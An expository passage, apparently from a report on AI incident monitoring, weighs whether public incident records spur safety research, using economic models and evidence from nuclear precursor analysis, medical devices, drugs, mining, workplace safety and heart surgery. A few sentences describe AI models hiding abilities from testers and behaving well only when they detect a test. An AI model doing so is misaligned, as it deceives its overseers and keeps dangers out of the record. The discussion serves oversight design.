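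Public monitoring can also increase research if the incident record lets buyers compare products, because a safe developer then no longer has to give up profit to prove its safety. The record of a first product arrives too late to affect the research behind it, so this works only if the developer expects buyers to learn about safety quickly and buyers use the record. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of naively optimistic customers reduces a company's incentive to disclose voluntarily. This supports making records compulsory, but the paper also finds that whether compulsory disclosure works better than liability depends on how much liability the company faces.

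Daughety and Reinganum assume that injury claims cannot bankrupt the company, which is reasonable for ordinary consumer products but doubtful for an AI disaster. If an accident did $100 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $10 billion, P could not exceed $10 billion. Even if better monitoring made the developer certain to pay that sum, the developer would still ignore most of the damage.

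Insurance weakens the link further if the insurer pays P and charges every developer the same premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by basing premiums on incident records, because a developer with a bad record would then pay more even in a year without a lawsuit.

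### What the developer learns

In the analysis so far, monitoring changes only what an incident costs. The developer can also learn from monitoring which incidents are common, and this can change its research even if B stays the same.

Suppose a product can cause two kinds of harm, bad medical advice and leaks of private data, and that research on one does not reduce the other. The developer believes each would cause one incident a year without research. With k = 0.1 and B = $50 million, the formula gives $16.1 million for each harm, or $32.2 million in total.

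Monitoring then reveals that the true rates are 2 a year for medical advice and 0.5 for leaks. The developer should now spend $23.0 million on medical advice and $9.2 million on leaks. The total is still $32.2 million, but $6.9 million has moved from one problem to the other, and expected incidents fall from 0.5 to 0.4 a year. (The total stays the same because one rate doubled while the other halved. Other corrections would change it.)

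Incident data can also make research more effective, for example by giving engineers real conversations in which the AI failed. In the theoretical model, this raises k. In the low-cost case with strong monitoring, raising k from 0.1 to 0.15 reduces the best research budget from $19.2 million to $15.5 million, and incidents still fall by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.20 a year. The developer spends less because fewer incidents remain for further research to prevent.

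If the cost per incident is low enough, the same improvement increases spending. At B = $10 million, the best budget rises from $6.9 million to $7.3 million, because research that was barely worth doing now returns more per dollar. Knowledge can therefore increase or decrease the amount of research.

### Effort moves to what people measure

The example of medical advice and data leaks assumed that monitoring would detect both, but in practice incident records include only some harms. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

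"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Both could be right, because a reward affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

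In the simplest version of the theory, the worker has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and does not mind risk. The best reward for each unit of measured work is

reward = V1 − s·V2

where V1 is the value to the employer of another unit of measured work, V2 is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose V1 is 10 and V2 is 8. If the tasks do not compete, s is 0 and the employer should pay the full 10. If each unit displaces half a unit of the other task, the best reward is 6. If the tasks help each other, so that s is −0.5, it is 14.

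Sometimes it is best to offer no reward for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without that attention, that any time spent on one task is taken from the other, and that the builder will do some work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for finishing on time would then lead the builder to neglect detail entirely, so the homeowner does better to pay only the fixed fee.

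In AI safety, the measured task is preventing harms that users and journalists notice. The unmeasured task includes studying dangers that have not yet caused an incident, such as a model hiding its abilities from its testers. If the same researchers do both, working to reduce recorded incidents will take time from the second task. If a better method of reading a model's internal workings helps with both, rewarding the first task could increase the second. Nobody seems to have estimated s for AI safety research. Companies can also improve their incident records without making their systems safer, as later evidence from mining and surgery will show.

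How much monitoring displaces research on unrecorded dangers depends largely on why the developer was doing that research. A bonus can do damage in the builder's case because the builder already does careful work without one. Similarly, a laboratory whose staff study these dangers because they care about long-term risk could do less of that research under monitoring. A company that minimises only its own costs, like the one in the model above, may never have studied those dangers, so monitoring would displace little.

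Holmstrom and Milgrom also find a remedy, which is for an employer to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A laboratory could judge one team by how well it reduces recorded incidents, and give another team a protected budget to study risks that incident records don't capture. If a manager moved money from that budget to the first team after every scandal, the two kinds of work would compete for resources again.

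### Disasters that have not happened

The harms that a protected team would study might include disasters that have never occurred. Incident counts provide little evidence about how likely these are. If each release has a probability p of causing a disaster, and releases are independent, the chance of 300 releases without one is (1 − p)^300. At p = 0.01, this is about 4.9%. So 300 releases without a disaster would rule out only rates of about 1 in 100 or higher at 95% confidence.

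A rate of one disaster per 100 releases would be alarming, because an industry with 20 releases a year would expect a disaster about every five years. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the industry would need almost 30,000 releases without a disaster. This calculation also assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than earlier ones, which may not hold because developers are trying to build models with new capabilities.

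Critics of monitoring can argue that incident data cannot guide research on the worst risks, because a laboratory that waited for the data would get its first clear evidence from a disaster. If the laboratory took the absence of recorded incidents as reassurance, monitoring would be worse than having no data.

### Learning from precursors

The best reply is that disasters often need several things to go wrong. Partial failures, in which only some of those things go wrong, are much more common, so people can learn from them first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has built a programme on this idea, which its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes. In 1978 a committee reviewing the NRC's main study of reactor risk recommended analysing the early steps of possible accidents as they appeared in real plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in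 1979, an inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up the programme.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Plant operators send the NRC the event reports that federal rules require, and a contractor screens them against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power.
2. An analyst reviews the events that remain and discards those that a simple calculation or argument shows to be minor.
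3. For the rest, the analyst puts what actually happened into a computer model of that particular plant and calculates how likely the reactor core was to suffer damage.

The calculation depends on the type of event. If something disturbed the plant, such as a sudden shutdown, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If a safety system was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

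The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has had both types. In June 1985 the reactor shut down with neither main feedwater pump working, and an operator's error then cut off the emergency supply to both steam generators. A relief valve also failed to close properly. The operators recovered, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at 1 in 100. In 2002 the plant had several faults that had not yet caused an emergency, including damage to the top of the reactor vessel and possible clogging of an emergency sump. The combined probability of core damage from these faults was 6 in 1,000.

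This approach can extract much more information from a record without disasters. Suppose 300 AI releases produced six near misses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 0.006, or 1 for every 50,000 releases, which is far more informative than a limit of 1 in 100. But if each near miss actually had a 1 in 10 chance, the figure becomes 1 in 500. The estimate also leaves out disasters that would happen without a near miss.

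Weighting events by severity also gives researchers better guidance than counting them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years. Two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk but less than 3% of the count.

The report also shows that few events need close study. Of 165 event reports issued in 2024, the initial screening removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that had no event report. Emergency diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, matching the programme's record, although the ten-year trend was not statistically significant. A research manager could reasonably look into diesel generators on that evidence.

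The NRC uses the results to improve its plant models, including how they treat several parts failing from the same cause, and sends its analyses to the operators. The NRC and the operators can therefore learn from incidents, but this example is not evidence that monitoring increases investment, because it does not show how much research they would have done without the programme.

Even in a mature industry, the method has gaps. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. The models did not cover earthquakes at every plant until the end of 2017. Operators do not usually report the failure of a single safety system when a parallel one remains available, so analysts can miss two overlapping failures. The programme also does not evaluate reports about security, which matters for AI because deliberate attacks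 are among the main worries.

AI developers face a more basic difficulty because they have no equivalent of the plant model. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves prevent core damage, and have data on how often each one fails. After the Hugging Face incident, nobody had an accepted way to calculate how close the incident had come to a catastrophe.

Some AI disasters may also have no visible precursors. Unlike a faulty pump, a model that can detect tests might behave better during them. If a model successfully concealed a dangerous tendency, the concealment would both make the danger serious and keep it out of the incident record.

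Precursor analysis could still help AI developers choose what to study. After each near miss, a developer could write down which safeguards failed, which one stopped the event, and what would have happened if that one had failed too. If the same safeguard kept stopping events after the others had failed, strengthening it would be a sensible research priority, even without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster.

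## Natural experiments: what medical firms researched after harms came to light

Precursor analysis shows that engineers can learn from near misses, but it doesn't show whether companies then do more research. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. For decades, medical regulators have collected reports of adverse events, which are unwanted outcomes in people using a drug or device, whether or not the product caused them. Patents, company accounts and applications to sell new products show much of what firms did afterwards.

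Economists have used sudden changes, such as the publication of hidden reports or a scandal over radiation, as natural experiments. Companies launched fewer new products after some of these changes and more after others. Safety research rose more consistently, although economists mostly measured it by counting patents.

### Six million hidden reports

Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, come closest to testing the effect of monitoring itself. They studied a change in how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of adverse events involving medical devices. Device makers must report these events within 30 days of learning of them, and the FDA normally puts the reports in a public database. In 1999 it began letting makers of some devices send quarterly summaries instead, to cut paperwork. The summaries did not fit the database's format,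 and the FDA did not publish them in any other form.

Few people knew about the programme, and sales representatives could make a device seem safer by leaving out the hidden reports. Kaiser Health News revealed the programme in March 2019. In June the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports covering 102 device markets, including surgical staplers and dental implants. The public database contained 9 million reports from the same period, but they covered more than 4,000 markets. Deaths were rarer and serious injuries more common in the hidden reports than in the public ones.

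The FDA had received these reports all along, and the event changed only who could see them. The study therefore tests the effect of publishing reports rather than of monitoring as a whole.

Cunningham and Kao compared markets that had hidden reports with markets that had none, using difference-in-differences on 5,180 device markets from 2003 to 2023. They counted applications to the FDA for new devices. Most go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). The riskiest devices usually need clinical trials.

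After the release, applications in the exposed markets fell by 19% relative to the others. The estimate hardly changed when Cunningham and Kao left out devices that the FDA had authorised for emergency use in the Covid-19 pandemic. When they also left out every company that made such devices, the fall was 16%.

The result has several weaknesses:

- Exposed markets were much busier than the rest before 2019, so they had further to fall. A comparison of markets with similar activity gave a fall of 18%, but it sorted markets only into those above and below the median.
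- About nine in ten observations (one market in one year) had no 510(k) application at all. The analysis uses logarithms, and zero has none, so the zeros must have needed some adjustment. The paper does not explain it, and the 19% could depend on it.
- The data include only applications that the FDA accepted, so a stricter regulator could also have produced the fall. Cunningham and Kao answer that the regulator already knew about the hidden reports and that patenting fell too, but they print no estimate for total patenting.
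- The paper is an unfinished draft, and its conclusion is still blank.

### Losing secrecy or learning about rivals

Publication could have reduced applications in two ways. It may have made risky devices less attractive to develop, because companies could no longer hide injuries. Companies may also have read their rivals' reports and decided that a whole type of device was riskier or less profitable than they had thought.

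The timing helps separate these explanations. The FDA started winding the programme down in 2017, and by 2018 companies in half of its previously active markets had stopped filing hidden reports. A company that lost its exemption in 2017 had to report new injuries publicly, but its rivals' old reports stayed hidden until June 2019. A fall in applications during the wind-down would therefore suggest that secrecy mattered, while a fall after June 2019 would suggest that companies were reacting to the information in the old reports.

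| | Wind-down from 2017 | Release in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per market | −3%, not distinguishable from zero | −17% |
| Chance that a company applies in one of its markets in a given year (average 4.3%) | −1.1 percentage points | −1.6 points |
| The same chance, where the company's own reports were hidden | −3.5 points, weak evidence | −0.8 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same chance, where another company's reports were hidden | −0.9 points, weak evidence | −1.6 points |

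Cunningham and Kao conclude that information about rivals was the main cause on average, though losing secrecy also mattered to companies with hidden reports of their own. The market-level figures support this, but the company-level figures are less clear because 1.1 and 1.6 points are close given their uncertainty.

There are other reasons for caution. Developing a device takes time, so if a company dropped a project in 2017 because it had lost its secrecy, the effect on applications might not appear until 2019. The release informed hospitals, patients and lawyers as well as rivals, so some companies may have cut back because they expected lower sales, without having learned anything about the technology.

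Applications also fell by about 20% in markets that had no hidden reports but whose devices were technologically related to those in exposed markets. Cunningham and Kao counted two markets as related if a device in one had cited a predicate in the other. They think companies learned about risks that the technologies shared. But a fall of the same size in markets without hidden reports could also mean that something else was reducing applications in busy markets generally.

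### Safer devices from fewer companies

Companies can develop fewer new devices without doing less safety research, so Cunningham and Kao also looked at what kind of devices companies developed. They separated companies that already had approved devices in markets with hidden reports (here called "established companies") from companies that did not ("newcomers"). Some newcomers were old firms from other parts of the industry.

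In the exposed markets, the chance that newcomers used a novel predicate in a given market and year rose by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.1% across all markets. The share of their patents that concerned safety rose by 5.3 points, compared with an average of 3.4%. There is weaker evidence that other inventors also cited their patents more often, a sign of quality in the paper's analysis.

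"Safer" here describes what the patents were about. Cunningham and Kao matched patent classes to device markets using keywords and measured the share of patents related to safety. They did not count injuries from the new devices. Their measure can include safety features that companies patented but never built, and it leaves out safety improvements that companies did not patent.

By contrast, the study found no clear turn towards safety among established companies. Their share of safety patents rose by only 0.6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and they became much less likely to use a novel predicate. These companies include those whose products had caused the hidden reports, so they are the closest match to an AI developer facing its own incident record.

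The paper's estimates don't show that established companies started more projects in less exposed markets, so the shift in research to those markets described in its abstract is only relative. Established companies with hidden reports cut their applications by 27% overall, relative to established companies with none. The cut was 21% in exposed markets and 65% in related ones. In all other markets, the estimated fall was 16%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

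The number of companies doing research in the exposed markets fell by about a third. Most of the drop came from companies already in those markets, but fewer companies entered as well. Newcomers devoted a larger share of their patents to safety, but there were fewer of them, and the paper does not report whether the total amount of safety research rose or fell.

### Public reports and lawsuits

Lawyers also search the FDA's database of published reports for companies to sue. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) used the same hidden programme to test whether published reports lead to lawsuits, following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. More public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but additional hidden reports, which lawyers could not search, did not. This is rare evidence for one link in the causal chain, that a recorded harm can give a company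 a legal reason to act.

Galasso and Luo then studied 37 mass lawsuits against device companies, which combined about 215,000 individual cases and typically lasted seven years. While a lawsuit was active, the sued company was about 40% less likely in a given year to apply to sell a new device in the affected category. The drop for competitors in the same category was about half as large. There was no such decline in the sued company's other product categories.

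Applications recovered around the second year after a lawsuit ended, however long the lawsuit had lasted. This suggests that companies were waiting for the case to finish. One reason to wait is that a redesigned product may help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective. A lawsuit can therefore delay the sale of a safer product even after engineers know how to make one.

Galasso and Luo found that companies filed more patents in the affected fields during lawsuits, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. That share returned to its earlier level when the lawsuits ended. A smaller proportion of reports about devices introduced during and after litigation involved death or injury. But without data on how often people used each device, nobody can tell whether the risk per use fell.

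Companies are not sued at random, so Galasso and Luo looked for outside causes of litigation. The first was the hidden programme, which protected some companies from lawsuits. This approach assumes that hiding reports affected new products only by preventing lawsuits. That assumption fails if Cunningham and Kao are right that secrecy itself encouraged riskier projects.

The second was a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims under state law. Lawsuits over those devices fell relative to lawsuits over risky devices cleared through the 510(k) process. An analysis using this change again linked litigation to fewer new products, so the evidence for that link does not depend entirely on the disputed assumption about secrecy.

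### CT scanners and a remedy within reach

New products and safety research both increased after a scandal over CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. It had used the wrong scanner settings. Reporters covered this and other overdoses extensively.

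Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents on ways to limit radiation or detect malfunctions with other patents on diagnostic devices that use radiation. After the scandal, the safety patents rose by more than 100% relative to the others. This comparison would exaggerate the increase if the scandal also discouraged other scanner research, so the researchers then compared the safety patents with patents on technologies that the scandal should have affected less. They still found an increase.

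Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices also rose compared with applications for other devices. Products with prominent radiation-safety features drove the rise.

Engineers had a plausible place to start on two kinds of new safety feature. Some manufacturers added simple alerts and notification systems, many of them under new standards from their industry association. Others adopted a method of constructing images that the industry had long since shelved. It was slower and gave poorer images, but it allowed much lower doses than adjusting the existing method could.

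Customers also gave manufacturers a reason to research safety. Medical providers performed fewer high-radiation procedures after 2010 but became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT systems. Galasso and Luo see this as evidence that buyers had become willing to pay more for safety. Companies whose scanners were not involved in the accidents responded too, and the largest manufacturers' share of innovation increased.

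This study shows that publicity about harm can change the direction of research, but it does not isolate the effect of monitoring. Intense press coverage of a few accidents triggered the change, and the study does not compare them with similar accidents that were recorded systematically. Patents also do not show how much companies spent or how far doses fell.

The manufacturers did much of the safety research, even though the hospital made the original error. AI developers might do the same when a deployer misuses a model, if customers blame the technology and will pay for a version that is harder to misuse.

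### Drug warnings and replacement products

The FDA's public health advisories about drugs depend more directly on monitoring. The agency reviews reports from doctors, patients and companies, and studies it sometimes requires after a drug goes on sale. In 2017 its surveillance office supported 7,446 safety reviews, and only 11 cases led to an advisory.

*Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) studied 175 advisories between 2000 and 2016, which affected 54 of the 607 listed drug companies in the sample. It compared companies that had received an advisory within the previous three years with companies that had not.

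After an advisory, R&D spending as a share of total assets rose by 21 percentage points. The share averaged 59% across the whole sample. It could rise without any extra spending if a company's assets shrank, for instance because it had lost sales. As a share of market value, spending rose by 4 percentage points, but market value can also fall after an advisory.

Krieger and colleagues found that companies' chance of acquiring a drug project from outside in a given year rose by about 8 percentage points, with no significant change in how many projects the companies started themselves. The additional acquisitions were in the same therapeutic area as the affected drug, and the increase came mainly from companies with few late-stage projects of their own.

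Krieger and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. A company that sells a diabetes drug has built factories, a sales team and relationships with doctors who treat diabetes. If the drug loses its market, the company can quickly use those assets again by buying another diabetes drug. In data on payments to doctors, companies cut promotional payments for the affected drugs by $846 a month per doctor and paid the same doctors $290 more to promote other drugs.

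By contrast, companies that were developing a drug in the affected area but had never had one approved there started fewer projects and fewer late-stage trials in that area. They had no sales team or factories to keep busy, so they had less to lose by leaving.

An acquisition raises the buyer's R&D spending, but much of the research may already have taken place elsewhere. The replacement drug may not be safer either. If an AI developer's research budget rose after an incident because it had bought a smaller company, the increase alone would not show that anyone was doing more safety research.

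Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins (2024), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater*, looked more directly at investment in safety. They report that companies increased R&D after shocks to products already on the market and made additional safety-related investments in their existing products. Competitors appeared to learn from these shocks and made similar investments.

Products that received this investment were more likely to progress through development and win approval. Companies that invested later had fewer and milder shocks. This does not prove that the investment caused these outcomes, because careful companies might both invest more and have safer products to begin with.

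The investments did little to limit the fall in demand that followed a shock. If customers do not come back when a company makes a product safer, its main remaining reasons to invest are to avoid another shock and to make future products easier to approve. In the CT case, by contrast, hospitals bought new equipment.

Drug warnings may also reduce future innovation. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee studied drug relabelling, which usually means adding stronger safety warnings, and estimated an average loss of between $569 million and $882 million. They attributed $186 million of this to the affected drugs over their remaining patent life, and the other $383 million to $696 million to a decline in future innovation.

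They obtained that figure by subtraction, so it could include other losses, such as damage to the company's reputation. It is also consistent with the rise in R&D spending that Krieger and colleagues found, because a company could spend more on research after a warning and still produce less from it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted. The table separates new products, safety work and general R&D spending.

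| Study | Event | New products or projects | Safety work | R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and Kao | FDA published hidden reports | Applications down 19% | Safety share of patents up 5.3 points among newcomers, no clear change among established companies | Not measured |
| Galasso and Luo, lawsuits | Mass litigation | Chance of an application down about 40% | Safety share of patents up during litigation | Not measured |
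| Galasso and Luo, CT scanners | Press coverage of overdoses | Applications up | Safety patents up over 100% | Not measured |
| Krieger and colleagues | FDA drug advisories | More acquisitions, no clear change in new internal projects | Not measured | Up 21 points as a share of assets |
| Akari and colleagues | Shocks to drugs on sale | Not compared here | Up | Up |

Safety work rose in all four studies that measured it, though in the study of hidden reports it rose only among newcomers. The number of new products fell in two studies and rose in one. A researcher who counted only new products would miss the increase in safety patents and conclude that the lawsuits had suppressed innovation.

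The effect on research also depended on how much safer the technology could become. In Galasso and Luo's model, fear of a product's risks increases research on safer versions and reduces research on riskier ones. Total research is likely to rise if existing products are much less safe than science allows, because companies then have many improvements to pursue. CT manufacturers, for example, had plenty of room to reduce radiation doses. If products are already nearly as safe as science allows, the loss of riskier projects can outweigh the new safety research.

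Device companies could leave a market more easily than drug companies because they could drop one type of device and keep selling many others. Drug companies had expensive assets tied to particular diseases, so they looked for replacement drugs.

Liability risk can also make suppliers withdraw. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. The surge greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on patents for the polymers. Galasso and Luo explain in their litigation paper that large suppliers stopped supplying implant makers because they faced legal costs out of proportion to the profits they expected from implants.

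Competitors' responses are the hardest to predict. A rival's failure may warn a company that it has the same fault, or give it a chance to take the rival's customers. Galasso and Luo cite work by Ball and colleagues finding that medical device recalls reduced innovation at the recalling companies and increased it at their rivals. Drug companies did roughly the reverse after advisories. Monitoring one company may therefore change research at others, but these studies do not establish whether that research would generally increase or decrease.

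Most of these studies also measure what companies did after a harm became public, so they leave out earlier research to avoid such harms. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which a higher risk of liability was associated with more R&D or more patents. A company might do more safety research because it expects public scrutiny, then launch fewer products once a lawsuit begins. The incentive model in the theory section is about the response to expected scrutiny, which these before-and-after comparisons mostly leave out. The release of the hidden reports is a partial exception because it also made future scrutiny more likely.

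### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence makes it plausible that publishing incident reports would affect AI research, including through lawsuits. When a public record identifies the product, lawyers can search for it, whoever made it. AI developers could also respond as device companies did, by delaying a redesigned product while a case is in court.

Medical companies are an imperfect comparison for AI developers because they must satisfy the FDA before selling most new devices. After reports of harm, a medical company can develop fewer products, but it has less freedom to reduce the testing behind each one. Most AI developers decide for themselves how much to test a model before release. They could keep releasing models at the same rate and change only the research behind each release, and a count of new products would not show that change.

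Clearance also makes it harder to release early and repair later. Makers of the riskiest devices need further FDA approval for significant design changes, and surgeons cannot quickly update implants already in patients. The medical studies therefore provide little evidence about the temptation to replace testing with quick repairs, which is much stronger for hosted chatbots. Monitoring is probably less favourable to research before release in AI than these studies suggest.

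AI developers would also leave a market differently. A company whose main product is a general-purpose model cannot easily abandon it after one kind of harm, but it can block a particular use. For example, if medical advice brought in little revenue and led to many lawsuits, a developer might forbid customers to build medical products on its model. This would resemble the polymer suppliers' withdrawal, and could reduce safety research at the companies that had depended on the model.

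The CT case suggests that monitoring will encourage research most where engineers already have an idea of what to try. A developer that learns its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can test new training data or add a filter. It has fewer promising options if it learns that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Incident reports could still persuade a public funder to support research on that problem, but these studies don't show whether that happens, because they cover companies that expected to sell the result.

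To learn from competitors' failures, AI developers would need better records than outsiders currently receive. The millions of medical device reports identified the manufacturer and the type of product. Developers will not be able to tell from California's anonymised yearly summary which competitor's method failed.

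## Published safety records in mining, workplaces, surgery and data security

Better records would matter only if publishing them changes what companies do. Economists have studied whether it does in mining, workplace safety, heart surgery and data security. They measured precautions, such as following safety rules and updating software, and outcomes, such as injuries and deaths. Their work can show whether a published record gives a company a reason to act. Because none of them measured research, it can't show whether the company then studies anything new.

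A record can also improve while safety stays the same. A company might report fewer of its incidents, turn away risky cases, or neglect whatever the record leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the last of these dangers in their analysis of measured and unmeasured tasks.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine-safety rule to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. Mine owners registered with the US securities regulator now had to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of them also had to announce it to investors within four business days.

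The mine-safety regulator already published all this on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. But the site listed citations mine by mine, often under the name of a subsidiary, and it had few visitors. The rule therefore added almost no new information and mainly changed who was likely to see it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses difference-in-differences to compare mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries per hour worked fell by 13%. But covered coal mines produced 7.1% less coal per hour of labour, a loss the researchers value at about 0.9% of revenue.

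Citations fell for minor violations, which companies did not have to publish, as well as for serious ones. Minor citations should have risen if inspectors had relabelled serious violations as minor, which they might have done if they were reluctant to record violations that investors would read about. Serious citations fell slightly more than minor ones, so some relabelling is possible, though the difference could be chance.

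The injury figures are harder to explain away. They include only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, and an operator who hides one risks prison. Companies did not have to list non-fatal injuries in their financial reports either, so the improvement went beyond the published numbers. (A few years of injury counts would probably miss slow harms such as lung disease from dust.)

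Some owners closed dangerous mines instead of making them safer. Among mines with the worst injury records, the likelihood of closure rose by 4% after the rule at covered mines relative to the others. Closing such a mine protects its miners, but the owner doesn't learn to run one safely. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that covered owners were selling more of their worst mines to private companies, which would have improved the owners' published records but left the miners in the same danger.

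The disaster itself might have made publicly traded companies more careful than private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a safety law that applied to every mine, and found that the two groups responded alike.

Investors seem to have supplied at least part of the pressure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% in the two days after a company announced an imminent danger order, and by 2% after its first such announcement. Before the rule, when these orders appeared only on the regulator's website, prices did not react. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Christensen and colleagues mention that companies may also have spent more on safety research, but did not measure that spending.

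### Press releases about a neighbour's violations

Publicity about one company can also change what nearby companies do. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplace safety, set a national policy on press releases. If an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, OSHA sent details of the violations to local newspapers and the trade press.

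OSHA issued press releases about penalties above a cutoff. An employer with a $41,000 penalty got a press release and one with a $39,000 penalty did not, although the two were probably similar. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had no obvious reason to bargain for a penalty just below it.

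After a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of "at least 40", so the direction of the effect is much more certain than the equivalent number of inspections.

Inspectors recorded the violations, so employers could not have caused the fall by reporting less. Johnson also found that OSHA opened fewer inspections after deaths and other very serious accidents, which employers would find hard to conceal. Neither measure would show whether an employer had handed its most dangerous work to a contractor in another town.

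Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. Johnson thinks employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers who had read about the violations. If managers had instead been learning from the press release what inspectors were looking for, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved too. Local newspaper coverage strengthened the effect, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper.

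The neighbours' response may be the part of this study most useful for AI. If a regulator publicised one developer's failure, other developers might check for the same fault without the regulator having to inspect them all.

### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Early studies, mostly of New York, found that the quality of care improved dramatically.

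Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, argued that those studies had followed the wrong patients, because most bypass operations are planned and a surgeon can decline a patient who might die and worsen the surgeon's score. Heart attacks are emergencies, and hospitals admit almost everyone who arrives alive, so they followed elderly heart attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994, whether or not the patients had surgery. The table gives the changes in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states.

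| | Patients who had bypass surgery | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness beforehand (hospital spending in the previous year) | −3.9% | +3.4% |
| Deaths within a year | −1.2 percentage points | +0.45 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Return to hospital with heart failure within a year | +0.1 points, not distinguishable from zero | +0.5 points |

After the report cards were published, deaths among heart attack patients as a whole did not fall, and more of these patients returned to hospital with heart failure. Looking only at patients who had surgery would suggest that the report cards saved lives, because those patients were healthier before their operations than earlier surgery patients had been. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier.

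Patients who were already ill before their heart attack did worst. The share readmitted with heart failure, normally 9.4%, rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than it did among healthier patients. The additional bypass operations all went to healthier patients. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon, even though the report cards did not cover that procedure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of very sick people.

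In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall in the short run.

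### How turning patients away improves a score

Adjusting for illness should remove the reason to avoid sick patients, because a surgeon who takes them gets credit for the additional risk. It fails when the surgeon can see something that the state's records leave out. Here is an invented example:

1. A surgeon has 100 candidates for surgery. Eighty have no other serious illness, and 2% of them would die after the operation.
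2. The other 20 have diabetes. The state's records show only that they are diabetic, and the state predicts that 10% of them would die.
3. The surgeon can tell that ten have mild diabetes, with a 4% risk of death, and ten have severe diabetes, with a 16% risk.
4. The patients with severe diabetes still need the operation, because 30% of them would die without it.
5. The surgeon turns those ten away.

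| | Operates on everyone | Turns away ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Death rate after surgery | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Deaths that the state predicts | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted score (expected ÷ predicted) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Expected deaths without surgery | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total expected deaths among the 100 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The surgeon's adjusted score improves by 23% without any gain in skill, while total deaths rise by 39%. The report card counts only patients who had the operation, so it omits the three deaths among patients who did not.

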